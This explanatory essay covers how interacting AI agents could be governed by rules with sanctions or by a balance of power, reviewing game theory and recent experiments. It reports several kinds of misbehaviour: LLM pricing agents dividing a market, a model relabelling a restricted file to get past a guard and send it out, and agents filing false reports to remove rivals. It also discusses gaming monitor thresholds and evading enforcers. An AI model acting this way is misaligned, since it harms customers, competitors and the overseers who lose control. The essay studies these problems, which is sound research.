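# Rules or balance of power: how interacting AI agents could be kept in check

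## What does it mean to govern AI agents by rules, or by a balance of power?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. It may buy goods, run software or negotiate with other agents on behalf of a person or a company. When many agents interact, some can gain at the expense of others, so they need to be restrained. Rule-based enforcement does this by stating rules, detecting and judging breaches, and imposing sanctions, which are penalties on an agent or its operator for breaking a rule. Under a balance of power, no party and no likely coalition is strong enough to dominate the rest. Each party is restrained by fear of how the others would respond, which is called mutual deterrence. Political thinkers have argued for centuries about both approaches as ways to govern people and states. How far either applies to AI agents is a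 newer and much more open question.

A manufacturer might use an AI agent to buy components every week from a supplier's agent, with each firm telling its agent to get the best terms it can. The supplier's agent could ship parts below the agreed grade, and the buyer's agent could report faults in good parts and withhold payment. Either trick would make the agent's firm extra money that week, but if both agents cheat every week, both firms end up worse off than if they had traded honestly.

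Under rule-based enforcement, the two firms trade in a marketplace with an operator. The marketplace has rules (parts must meet the grade, and payment is due in seven days) and a way to detect violations, such as random tests of shipments. Somebody judges whether a bad batch was a fraud or an accident in transit, and offenders face a sanction, such as a fine or a suspension. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing AI agents with these same parts. A public file declares the rules, a monitor reads the agents' action logs, and a controller moves offenders into states such as "warned", "fined" or "suspended". A companion paper applies the scheme to pricing agents in a simulated market. *Institutional AI* also borrows a distinction from the study of human institutions, in which a norm tells someone what they must or must not do and a rule adds an "or else".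 According to the paper, training and prompting give an AI system only norms, which it may override when they conflict with a strong enough goal.

Mutual deterrence has no operator and needs three conditions: each side can hurt the other, each is willing to do so, and each knows both facts about its rival. PolicyEd's *Deterrence*, an introduction to the military version, calls these capability, credibility and clear communication. In the components trade, the buyer's agent can hurt the supplier by cutting its orders or by cheating back. Its willingness is less clear, since it would lose good business too. The supplier's agent also has to believe the threat. Henry Kissinger treated belief as central in a 1960 book, in passages reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Psychology of Deterrence* (2014). He wrote that a bluff the opponent takes seriously deters better than a real threat the opponent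 takes for a bluff, and that a weaker country can deter a stronger one if it visibly cares more about what is at stake.

### One game, worked both ways

Suppose a week's trade is worth 3 to each firm if both agents are honest and 1 to each if both cheat. If only one agent cheats, its firm gets 5 and the other firm gets 0. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

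| | Supplier's agent is honest | Supplier's agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer's agent cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single week, an agent gets a higher return by cheating, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. Two agents that each maximise their own return will therefore both cheat and get 1 each.

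Now the marketplace operator catches a cheat 40% of the time and fines it. Cheating an honest partner brings a gain of 5 − 3 = 2, so deterring it requires 0.4 × fine ≥ 2, or a fine of at least 5. At exactly 5 the agent is indifferent, and any higher fine makes honesty the better choice. The same fine also deters an agent whose partner cheats, because the gain there is only 1. If detection falls to 10%, the fine has to rise to 20, which is more than six weeks of honest profit and may be more than a small firm can pay.

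This result assumes that the agent weighs expected costs against gains and knows roughly how likely detection is. It also assumes that the operator can collect fines, doesn't fine honest traders by mistake, and doesn't take bribes. Pierucci and colleagues give a simpler condition, that the sanction exceed the largest gain from deviating. Their formula contains no detection probability, so as written it holds only if the monitor catches every breach. In the components trade, a fine of 2.1 would satisfy this condition, but at 40% detection the expected fine would be 0.84, which is less than the gain of 2 from cheating.

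A sanction can also grow with the offender's record. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail: both players serve one year if they cooperate and two if they defect, while a lone defector serves none and the other player serves three. An institution counts each player's defections, k, and adds λk years to the sentence for defecting, where λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds one year, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. With λ at 0.4, this happens when the count reaches three. The scheme punishes early defections lightly, and Harré suggests letting the count fade over time. It also depends on keeping each record linked to the same agent, because an agent that can return under a new name starts again from zero.

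Take the operator away and the agents have only each other. Suppose each follows a harsh policy: trade honestly until the partner cheats, then cheat for ever after. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent puts on next week's payoff relative to this week's. Honest trade for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later week, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Comparing the two, honesty is at least as good when

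δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

One can read δ as patience, or as the chance that there will be a next week. On the second reading, two agents that will probably never meet again cannot deter each other this way, however patient they are.

The assumptions here differ from those behind the fine. The agents must not know which week is the last. If they did, both would cheat that week because no punishment could follow, so neither would have a reason to be honest the week before, and so on back to the start. The victim must also notice the cheating. If the buyer's agent spots only 40% of bad shipments, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1/1.4, or about 0.71. A false alarm, such as an honest batch that breaks in transit, ends honest trade for good.

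Agents must also be willing to retaliate. Permanent retaliation leaves the retaliator with 1 a week instead of 3. The threat is still consistent, because cheating back is the best reply to a partner that always cheats. But both firms would gain from agreeing to start afresh, and an agent that foresees this has less to fear from cheating now. Milder policies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, avoid the permanent breakdown. Harré compares tit-for-tat with central sanctions, which require monitoring, enforcement, coordination and keeping the rules up to date. Tit-for-tat needs no such central system, but the agents themselves bear the occasional loss and the burden of retaliating.

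### Making a breach impossible, or making it costly

In both calculations, the agents can still cheat, but a designer can sometimes remove that option. For example, the marketplace could hold the buyer's payment in escrow and release it automatically when a scanner confirms the grade of the parts, so the buyer's agent couldn't withhold it. Making a forbidden act technically impossible, instead of punishing it afterwards, is called regimentation.

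The distinction comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, groups of software agents that operate under explicit norms, which began long before today's language models. One working example is AMELI (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004), software for running an "electronic institution", roughly a meeting place for agents with its rules in code. Its designers assumed that the agents would be self-interested, might be fraudulent, and would be written by different people in different programming languages. The agents never talk to each other directly. Every message passes through AMELI, which checks it against the protocol and blocks it if it is invalid. In an example auction with many buyers and sellers, the protocol can allow a buyer to accept only the lowest offer, and AMELI blocks an attempt to accept any other before it reaches the market. Filtering messages cannot by itself make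 an agent send a payment it owes, so AMELI also keeps a list of each agent's outstanding obligations.

Where regimentation works, it is often better than fines. But it reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes, because some courses of action are no longer available to them. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds two practical drawbacks. Somebody has to be able to build the barrier, either in the agent's own program or in the world around it. The barrier also makes no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency.

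In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum use chess to show how the method of enforcement can change a game even when its rules stay the same. On a computer board, nobody can move a rook like a bishop. With a flawless automatic referee, a player can make the illegal move and will certainly be punished, but might do it anyway to distract the opponent. With a human referee who sometimes misses violations, players can get away with them, and a reputation for honest play becomes valuable. They also describe a postal service that makes every recipient open the parcel in front of the courier. No damaged parcel would slip through, but deliveries would become slow and irritating. They expect most institutions to make breaches of a few norms impossible and to punish breaches of the rest. That seems right for the components trade too, with escrow for the payment and spot checks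 and fines for the quality of the parts.

Sanctions have another weakness when the offender is software. According to a definition from a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, agents in a normative system can decide whether to follow the norms. How they decide depends on who built them. Grossi and colleagues point out that a fine restrains an agent only if its budget is limited and its owner wants it to buy a lot. Probation works on people partly through shame, but most agents would not recognise it as a warning. An agent that does understand sanctions may treat a fine as a price and pay it whenever the breach is worth more, as in the 40% calculation above. A large enough fine deters that agent, but an agent whose objective doesn't include money is harder to deter.

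### Order with a sovereign and without one

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who fear others will break a promise have reason to break it first, so they need a common power strong enough to make keeping it the safe choice. No such power stood above the kings of his day, whom he compared to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Scholars of international relations start from this absence of a government above states, which they call "anarchy" and which need not mean chaos. Kenneth Waltz argued that states under anarchy tend to balance against whoever threatens to dominate. Hedley Bull, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), held that states keep a fair amount of order without a sovereign, through the balance of power but also through diplomacy and international law. Neither writer thought that a balance guarantees peace, and Bull counted war among the means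 of preserving the balance.

Writers on AI call the two ends of this range a multipolar world and a singleton. A multipolar world has several AI systems or blocs of comparable power. A singleton is a single decision-maker, AI or human, with no rival able to resist it. A balance of power requires a multipolar world by definition. Rule-based enforcement requires an enforcer stronger than anyone it has to punish, and an enforcer stronger than anyone else in the world is a singleton. Most real enforcers have power over only a limited group. A marketplace operator, for example, has power over its traders but very little over anyone else.

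### Three levels

People who claim that AI agents will "keep each other in check" often conflate situations that have little in common, so it helps to ask whose agents they are.

The simplest level is a group of agents inside one deployment. A software company might run one agent that plans, another that writes code and a third that reviews it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents have roles but no objectives of their own, so the whole system is the smallest unit that acts independently. Rules are easy to enforce at this level because the operator can read the agents' logs, rewrite their instructions and switch them off. The operator has to worry about collusion, for instance a reviewer that approves the coder's bad work.

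The buyer's and supplier's agents belong to the next level, which covers agents from different developers. Neither firm can inspect or shut down the other's agent, and an enforcer has to establish attribution, meaning which agent did something and which person or company is behind it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) sets out five areas for action at this level: standard agent IDs and registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Of the four parts of rule-based enforcement, these cover detection well but judgment only indirectly, through liability law.

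Developers and states build, own or regulate the agents. Courts can bind a company within one country, but no similar enforcer exists between governments, so some proposals rely on threats instead. Under one of them, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage it.

Evidence from one level, such as firms, does not automatically apply to another, such as the agents they run. Lee and colleagues give the example of trading programs on financial exchanges, which interact constantly under strict rules but carry out fixed strategies. They consider this a society of trading firms rather than agents. A fine affects the firm, which then changes its software. Grossi and colleagues made the same point about simple agents in general, noting that blocking one is less a punishment for the agent than a reason for its developer to redesign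 it. Sanctions on a company have a less direct effect on more autonomous agents, and even a severe one may not change what an agent does that day.

### Rules need power behind them

The two approaches can be combined, and in practice it would be hard to have rules without some balance of power. Suppose the marketplace operator can collect a fine of at most 3. At 40% detection the expected fine is 1.2, less than the gain of 2 from cheating, so the fine alone does not deter it. Retaliation alone, at the same detection rate, works only if δ is at least 0.71. But if the operator fines the first proven breach and then stops intervening, and the victim responds to the same finding by cheating forever after, honesty holds from δ = 0.5 upwards. Retaliation alone would need perfect detection to reach that threshold. The operator must not fine the victim for retaliating, so the rules have to say when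 retaliation is allowed.

Power also matters at the top of a system of rules, because any enforcer may fail to enforce. Grossi and colleagues point out that a norm needs further norms about checking for breaches and reacting to them, and that those need enforcing too. The series stops only at a level where breaches are impossible or go unpunished, as with the rulings of a supreme court. They thought that electronic institutions could escape this, because the designer programs the referee and can count on it to behave. In a footnote they allowed that this assumption might fail if institutions hired outside agents to do the enforcing. A marketplace that uses another company's language model as its monitor is doing this. Its operator can add a second monitor to check the first, which moves the problem up a level, or rely on traders being able to leave for a rival marketplace if the monitor is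 crooked. The second remedy is a small balance of power, and it works only while a rival marketplace exists.

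## Do written rules backed by sanctions change what AI agents do?

In January 2026 Pierucci and colleagues tested their scheme on language models that ran competing firms. They compared a market with no rules, one with a written ban on collusion, and one where a monitor and a controller could fine or suspend offenders. Sanctions cut collusion sharply, but the written ban alone made no reliable difference. Other experiments complicate both findings.

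### A market that two firms can divide

The test uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms each make products A and B. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. The first firm pays 40 to make a unit of A and 50 to make a unit of B, and the second firm has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units a round.

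If each firm picks its best quantities given what the other is doing, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own plan alone, and it is the experiment's benchmark for competition. Now suppose the firms agree to what economists call market division, and each leaves the product that costs it more to make to its rival. Each firm then has a monopoly in one product, makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Both firms gain 356 a round, and their customers pay more.

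The models could not message each other. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and each round they saw their own notes and the prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 past rounds. The design copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which older OpenAI models divided the market without being told to in all ten reported runs with unequal costs.

### The ban and the governance graph

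The written ban was a notice in each firm's prompt. It prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and it warned that somebody might be monitoring the firm's decisions. It also told the firm to keep setting whatever quantities maximised its own profit.

The third regime added the scheme's public file, monitor and controller. The file, which is fixed before the run starts, contains a governance graph, which maps the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. The controller can make only these moves. The monitor, a program that uses no language model, checks the public market data for four patterns: firms changing output in step, firms' quantities staying unusually close together, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The controller records every sanction in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

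| Standing | Consequence for the firm | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, rising with repeated breaches, with a minimum of 200 | A clean record, or credits for at least two rounds of recovery |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

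In their framework paper, Pierucci and colleagues prefer a ladder of sanctions to a switch between "active" and "suspended" because a switch would punish a small pricing anomaly as heavily as a cartel. Cautious firms might then avoid legitimate competition, while aggressive ones might accept an occasional suspension as a normal part of doing business.

Each round, the software showed each firm its own standing and its rival's, what the firm had paid so far, and how to recover, mostly by spreading production over both products. It never changed the quantities a firm chose.

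### What happened in the runs

Three of the six model configurations paired a model with a copy of itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three paired different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Pierucci and colleagues scored every run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how much firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive benchmark.

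| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Share of output in main product, more specialised firm | 82% | 81% | 67% |

The last row converts the paper's specialisation index into shares of output. The competitive benchmark is a 64% share, so the governance graph brought firms most of the way back to it.

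Collusion fell under the graph in all six configurations, to mean tiers between 1.53 and 2.07. The written ban had mixed effects. With the ban, Grok-4 Fast's mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairing different models made no consistent difference. When each configuration is treated as one observation, the comparison between the graph and each alternative has a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with six pairs. This is good evidence for the small, fast 2025 models tested, and weaker evidence for any others.

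The threat of sanctions was rarely enough on its own. The controller intervened in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. Most firms apparently started to divide the market and changed course after the controller acted.

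### The deterrence condition with the actual fines

The framework paper's condition for deterrence left out the chance of detection. The Cournot paper includes it:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. In this market, full division gives Δπ = 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 630, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine in each round is at least 356/630, or 56%. The required chance drops to 26% with a 75% fine and to 20% with a 100% fine.

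Warnings cost firms nothing and sanctions began only around round five, and this delay makes deterrence harder. Five rounds of full division earn a firm an extra 1,778, which three fines at the lowest rate or one at the highest would cancel. The 427 fines average about 2.4 per firm per run, so the schedule was probably severe enough to make lasting collusion unprofitable, though a firm that colluded early and then stopped could still come out ahead.

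### How much the collusion score captures

The tier measures which firm makes what, which is only loosely connected to what customers pay. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, favouring opposite products, 85 units of each sell at 57.5, below the competitive price of 63. Each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than under competition, yet the scale would still class this as severe collusion. Some of the "collusion" in the ungoverned runs may therefore have been poor play that harmed only the firms.

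The profit figures do not resolve this. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 with no rules and 22.1 under the graph, but these numbers match a comparison of profit over a whole run with competitive profit from a single round. Fines also reduce the 22.1 figure, so lower profit may not mean lower prices.

The monitor also tracked specialisation and concentration, the two measures that determine the tier, and the notices told firms how to improve on them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. No firm received the notices without the fines, so the experiment shows only that the whole package changed behaviour. The fines may have had less effect than the personal, regularly updated feedback.

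Results from markets where firms set prices instead of quantities give reason to take this possibility seriously. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion drove prices below the Nash level, almost down to cost. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), fines imposed by a "Warden" agent had little effect on a small DeepSeek model. On a scale where full monopoly profit scores 1, the model scored 0.44 without the Warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within random variation. When the same model was told to avoid collusion, its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 and its profit score fell to 0.19, which suggests that it was confused more than that it was complying.

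The effect of a ban may also depend on its wording. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that small changes in a prompt can substantially change how far agents price above the competitive level. Pierucci and colleagues tested only one wording of a ban. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier interventions, including theirs, act while collusion is forming. Breaking up established collusion may be harder.

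### A setting where the written rule worked

A written rule did much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026), which reports 5,280 short simulations, or episodes, from a research programme called POLIS. In the main experiment, a planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha, holds a confidential file and needs a specialist for its task. The file may go to another organisation, Beta, only with approval or after an authorised removal of its sensitive content. Using Beta's specialist brings a payoff of 10, or 9 if the agent asks for approval first. Keeping the work inside Alpha brings 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on how much pressure the experimenter applies.

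The agent has at most six actions. An ordinary program decides which actions take effect and whether they break the rule. The main experiment had 2,304 episodes, 384 for each of six arrangements, spread over four models. Two arrangements used a guard, a program that blocks forbidden actions and lets the agent try something else.

| Arrangement | Violations in 384 episodes | Task completed without a violation |
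|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule ("constitution") | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks where the authority came from | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 failures of the label-checking guard occurred in scenarios that Abdullah X had built to expose its weakness. In these scenarios, an ordinary operation such as relabelling could change the file's visible permission to "allowed" although nobody had lifted the original restriction. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 detected that the rule blocked the transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. It accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the four models never used the loophole. The better guard tracked the original restriction through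 every change and lifted it only for an approval or an authorised removal.

The two zeros in the table have different causes. With the constitution in their prompts, agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. With the better guard, agents attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked them all. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then finished the task legitimately. The constitution therefore works only as long as the model follows it, while the guard also blocks forbidden transfers by a model that doesn't. Even for these models, zero violations in 384 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

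### Why the two results need not conflict

The POLIS rule concerns a single act, and an agent can tell before sending a file whether that would break it. Market division is a pattern that two firms create over many rounds, so no single quantity breaks the ban. Even a firm that competes fairly makes more of its cheaper product.

Agents also give up less by obeying the rules in POLIS, where an agent that asks for approval gets a payoff of 9 instead of 10. In the Cournot market, a firm that goes back from full market division to competition loses about a fifth of its profit and has no approved way to recover it. Firms there could also learn over many rounds what was most profitable, while a POLIS episode lasts at most six actions.

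The texts differ too. The POLIS constitution says that relabelling doesn't lift a restriction and tells the agent what to do instead. When Abdullah X used a brief rule without these details, agents broke it 27 times. The Cournot notice bans market division in general terms and then repeats the instruction to maximise profit. Any of these differences could explain why one ban held and the other didn't, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time. So far, written rules seem most likely to hold when they name a specific act and offer an acceptable alternative.

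POLIS also provides no direct evidence about sanctions, because its guards are a form of regimentation, which prevents violations instead of punishing them. Guards like these can't block market division, because a program would have to forbid quantities that are harmless in themselves.

A smaller POLIS experiment shows that a published limit can become a target, though the effect was small. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and no agent's request could count for more than 30. When Abdullah X revealed this cap to self-interested agents that needed less than 30 units, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, they rose from 2 to 16. Adding a sentence that told agents to ask only for what they needed brought both counts to zero.

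### When agents turn enforcement against their rivals

In the Cournot market, agents had no say in whom the controller punished. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another and found that some used reports to get rid of competitors (*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ICML).

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated settings. Marketing agents compete for votes from simulated social media users, chatbots compete to give the answer that users prefer, and fishing fleets share a lake whose stock can collapse. Each setting has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half the agents are well behaved and half are not. They trained some of the bad agents on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings, and told others to win at all costs, in some cases with hints or orders to misuse reports.

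Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did. As a result, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse the system or suggested that they do so. One said it had reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

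In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. A rival that overfishes reduces everyone's catch, so agents benefited from reporting real offenders. Agents told to win at all costs still filed false reports, and most of the fleet was gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling a report. Their score measures how well a mechanism removes agents that broke a norm while sparing those that didn't, and a score of 1 is no better than chance. The three middle columns show scores with the specially trained bad agents, and the last column shows each mechanism's lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

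| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked: a small language model verifies the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire: a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote: reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
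| EscRepVote: as RepVote, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did best against agents with explicit orders to abuse reports, reaching 6.83 in the chatbot setting. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake, and it did worse than chance with the specially trained agents in that setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the better choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

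Its advantage comes from the way it calculates reputation. An agent with v valid reports on its record has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty),

so a newcomer starts at 2/3. While its reputation stays at that level or above, one report from it is enough to trigger a check. RepVote's penalty is simply the number of false reports. An agent can therefore make one report in three false and keep its influence. Under EscRepVote the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second 6 and the third 9. A newcomer's reputation falls to 1/3 after one false report, and it needs six valid reports to recover. After a second it needs another twelve. Out of 300 reports, an agent could slip in about 100 false ones under RepVote but only about 10 under EscRepVote. The derivation assumes a lone agent with fixed habits, so a group that coordinates its reports might do better.

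These scores measure which agents a mechanism removes, not whether the remaining agents behave better for fear of removal, which the Cournot experiment tried to measure. Ye and Steinhardt's results are still a warning for any scheme that relies on reports from interested parties. Human courts have the same problem with malicious complaints, and a lasting penalty for those who make them, the remedy here, is a familiar one.

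### What a sanction needs besides force

The naive mechanism already imposed the maximum penalty, so harsher punishment would not have fixed it. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, an ICML 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues more broadly that agents sharing tools, computing power or a codebase face the problems of a commons, such as free-riding and overuse, even if each agent is well aligned on its own. Sanctions can help, but they can also take a lot of resources to apply or set off cascades of punishment from which the group does not recover. The paper therefore separates sanctions from the functions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. It proposes testing a model together with its institution, across different tasks, mixes of agents, forms of enforcement and ways of repairing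 relations after a breach.

The experiments above give some support to this list. Interpretability may help explain the large change in behaviour that accompanied the Cournot notices, which told firms what was wrong and how to fix it. Backfire lacks proportionality because it punishes an honest error as heavily as a campaign of false reports. Reversibility matters because any monitor makes mistakes, and an agent under a permanent sanction has no reason to improve.

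However, a way to regain good standing only helps if the agent uses it. In one Cournot run, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini paid a fine of 1,442 in round 11, about as much as it would have earned in a round of competition. In round 25 it still had penalised status and had not completed a single clean round, even though the recovery rules were in its prompt throughout.

Legitimacy is harder to test in a simulation. On their conference poster, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into agent institutions as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems could one day run those institutions themselves. In all the experiments here, the researchers wrote the rules and the agents could not contest them.

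### An enforcer that nobody can escape or attack

The researchers also controlled enforcement. In the Cournot market, the software deducts each fine from the firm's payoff and sets a suspended firm's output to zero. A firm can only choose quantities and write notes to itself. It can't hide production, refuse to pay, bribe the monitor or break into it, move to an unregulated market, or return under a new name with a clean record. The deterrence condition holds only while firms lack these options. A firm that could leave at no cost would do so rather than pay a fine larger than its profit from staying.

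The fines are numbers in a prompt. The model reads that it has lost 630 and adjusts its next answer, but no one loses any money. The owner of a deployed trading agent would have real money at stake, and might respond by complying or by telling the agent to avoid detection. Pierucci and colleagues list further gaps, including markets with three or more firms, open communication between firms, and deliberate attempts to find loopholes. POLIS is narrower still. Its main experiment has three roles, but only the planning agent makes decisions, so it cannot show how agents might conspire.

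*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions, which would help separate the effects that these studies combine. Such tests would be more informative if the agents could also leave the institution or tamper with its enforcer. Ye and Steinhardt gave agents one limited way to influence enforcement, and some misused it without prompting. Even their study did not include attacks on the language model that checks the reports.

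How much this matters depends on who runs the agents. A company that hosts every agent on its own platform is in much the same position as the experimenters, so the results carry over fairly well, provided its agents can't break into the controls. The results carry over less well to a marketplace that deals with other companies' agents, because an excluded agent can keep trading elsewhere.

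## Can AI agents enforce rules on each other without a central authority?

In peer enforcement, participants punish rule-breakers themselves, without a central authority. For example, if an agent breaks one market's rules and leaves for another, the first market's operator can't fine it, but traders in the new market can refuse to deal with it if they know what it did and are willing to turn down its business. Peer enforcement has worked among people, sometimes for generations, but language-model agents have done much worse with it so far. When researchers let them pay to punish each other, their groups usually ended up no better off, and often worse.

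### A boycott needs a common verdict

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a legal order with no police or state, where the only punishment is collective action by ordinary participants. Medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe all had something close to this.

In the model, a seller trades repeatedly with two buyers and can cheat either of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a while. For example, suppose an honest week's trade between the seller and one buyer is worth 3 to each of them, and cheating a buyer brings the seller an extra 5. If only the cheated buyer stays away the following week, the seller loses 3 and still gains from cheating, so deterrence depends on the other buyer staying away too. The seller then loses 6, which is enough to deter it if it values next week's income at least 5/6 as much as this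 week's.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyer protects itself by giving up 3 over a wrong done to someone else. If it keeps buying, the other buyer learns not to count on its support, the two can no longer threaten a joint boycott, and the seller can cheat both of them from then on. Suppose trade would then be worth nothing to the buyers. By joining the boycott, the buyer gives up 3 now and preserves 3 in every later week, so joining is worthwhile if 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 0.5, where δ is again the weight on next week's payoff.

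The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. A buyer that boycotts alone loses 3 and deters nobody, so each needs to know that the other also considers the act cheating. They might honestly disagree about whether a shipment delayed by a storm counts. In the model, a public body settles this by classifying acts as wrongful or not. The body doesn't need the power to enforce its verdicts, but they have to be public. They also have to be close enough to each buyer's own sense of right and wrong that the buyer gains by supporting the system. Hadfield and Weingast think this explains some features of law, such as general rules, open procedures and a single recognised source of verdicts.

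Their model suggests that peer enforcement behaves like law when parties that lost nothing from a breach punish it anyway because it broke a rule they share, whereas an agent that hits back at whoever cheated it is only retaliating.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared water, pasture or fisheries, and found a good deal of such enforcement. In the ones that lasted, the monitors were members or answered to members, and sanctions started small and rose with repeated or more serious breaches. Harré's rising penalty for repeat defectors is a formal version of these graduated sanctions. A small first penalty reminds people that someone is watching without ruining a person who made a mistake. Monitoring often took little effort. Where farmers take irrigation water in turns, for example, the next farmer is already waiting at the ditch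 and will notice if the one ahead takes too long.

### Why each agent would rather leave punishment to the others

An agent usually gives up more to punish another agent than to watch it. Economists study this sacrifice with the public goods game. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a standard form of the game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Each of four players gets 20 points a round and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player, so contributing one point leaves the group 0.6 points better off overall but the contributor 0.6 points worse off. A free rider who keeps all 20 points ends up with 12 more than if it had contributed them all. In one version, players can then spend 1 point to take 3 away from another player, so the others can cancel the free rider's gain by spending 4 points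 in total.

Suppose those 4 points are just enough to make the free rider contribute everything in the next round. Each of the other three players then receives an extra 8 points. The punisher, who gave up points to punish, ends up 4 ahead, while the two who did nothing are 8 ahead. Each of the three would therefore prefer that someone else punish, and if they all wait, nobody does. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, points out that even a player who always cooperates is a free rider in this sense if it never punishes. In the last round, punishment can't improve anyone's future behaviour, so the punisher only loses points.

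People do punish each other. In human groups without punishment, contributions start at around half the endowment and then decline. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, with a range from 3 to 15.

### Language models with the power to punish

Bin Tareaf gave this option to small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, final-round contributions fell when punishment was available, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

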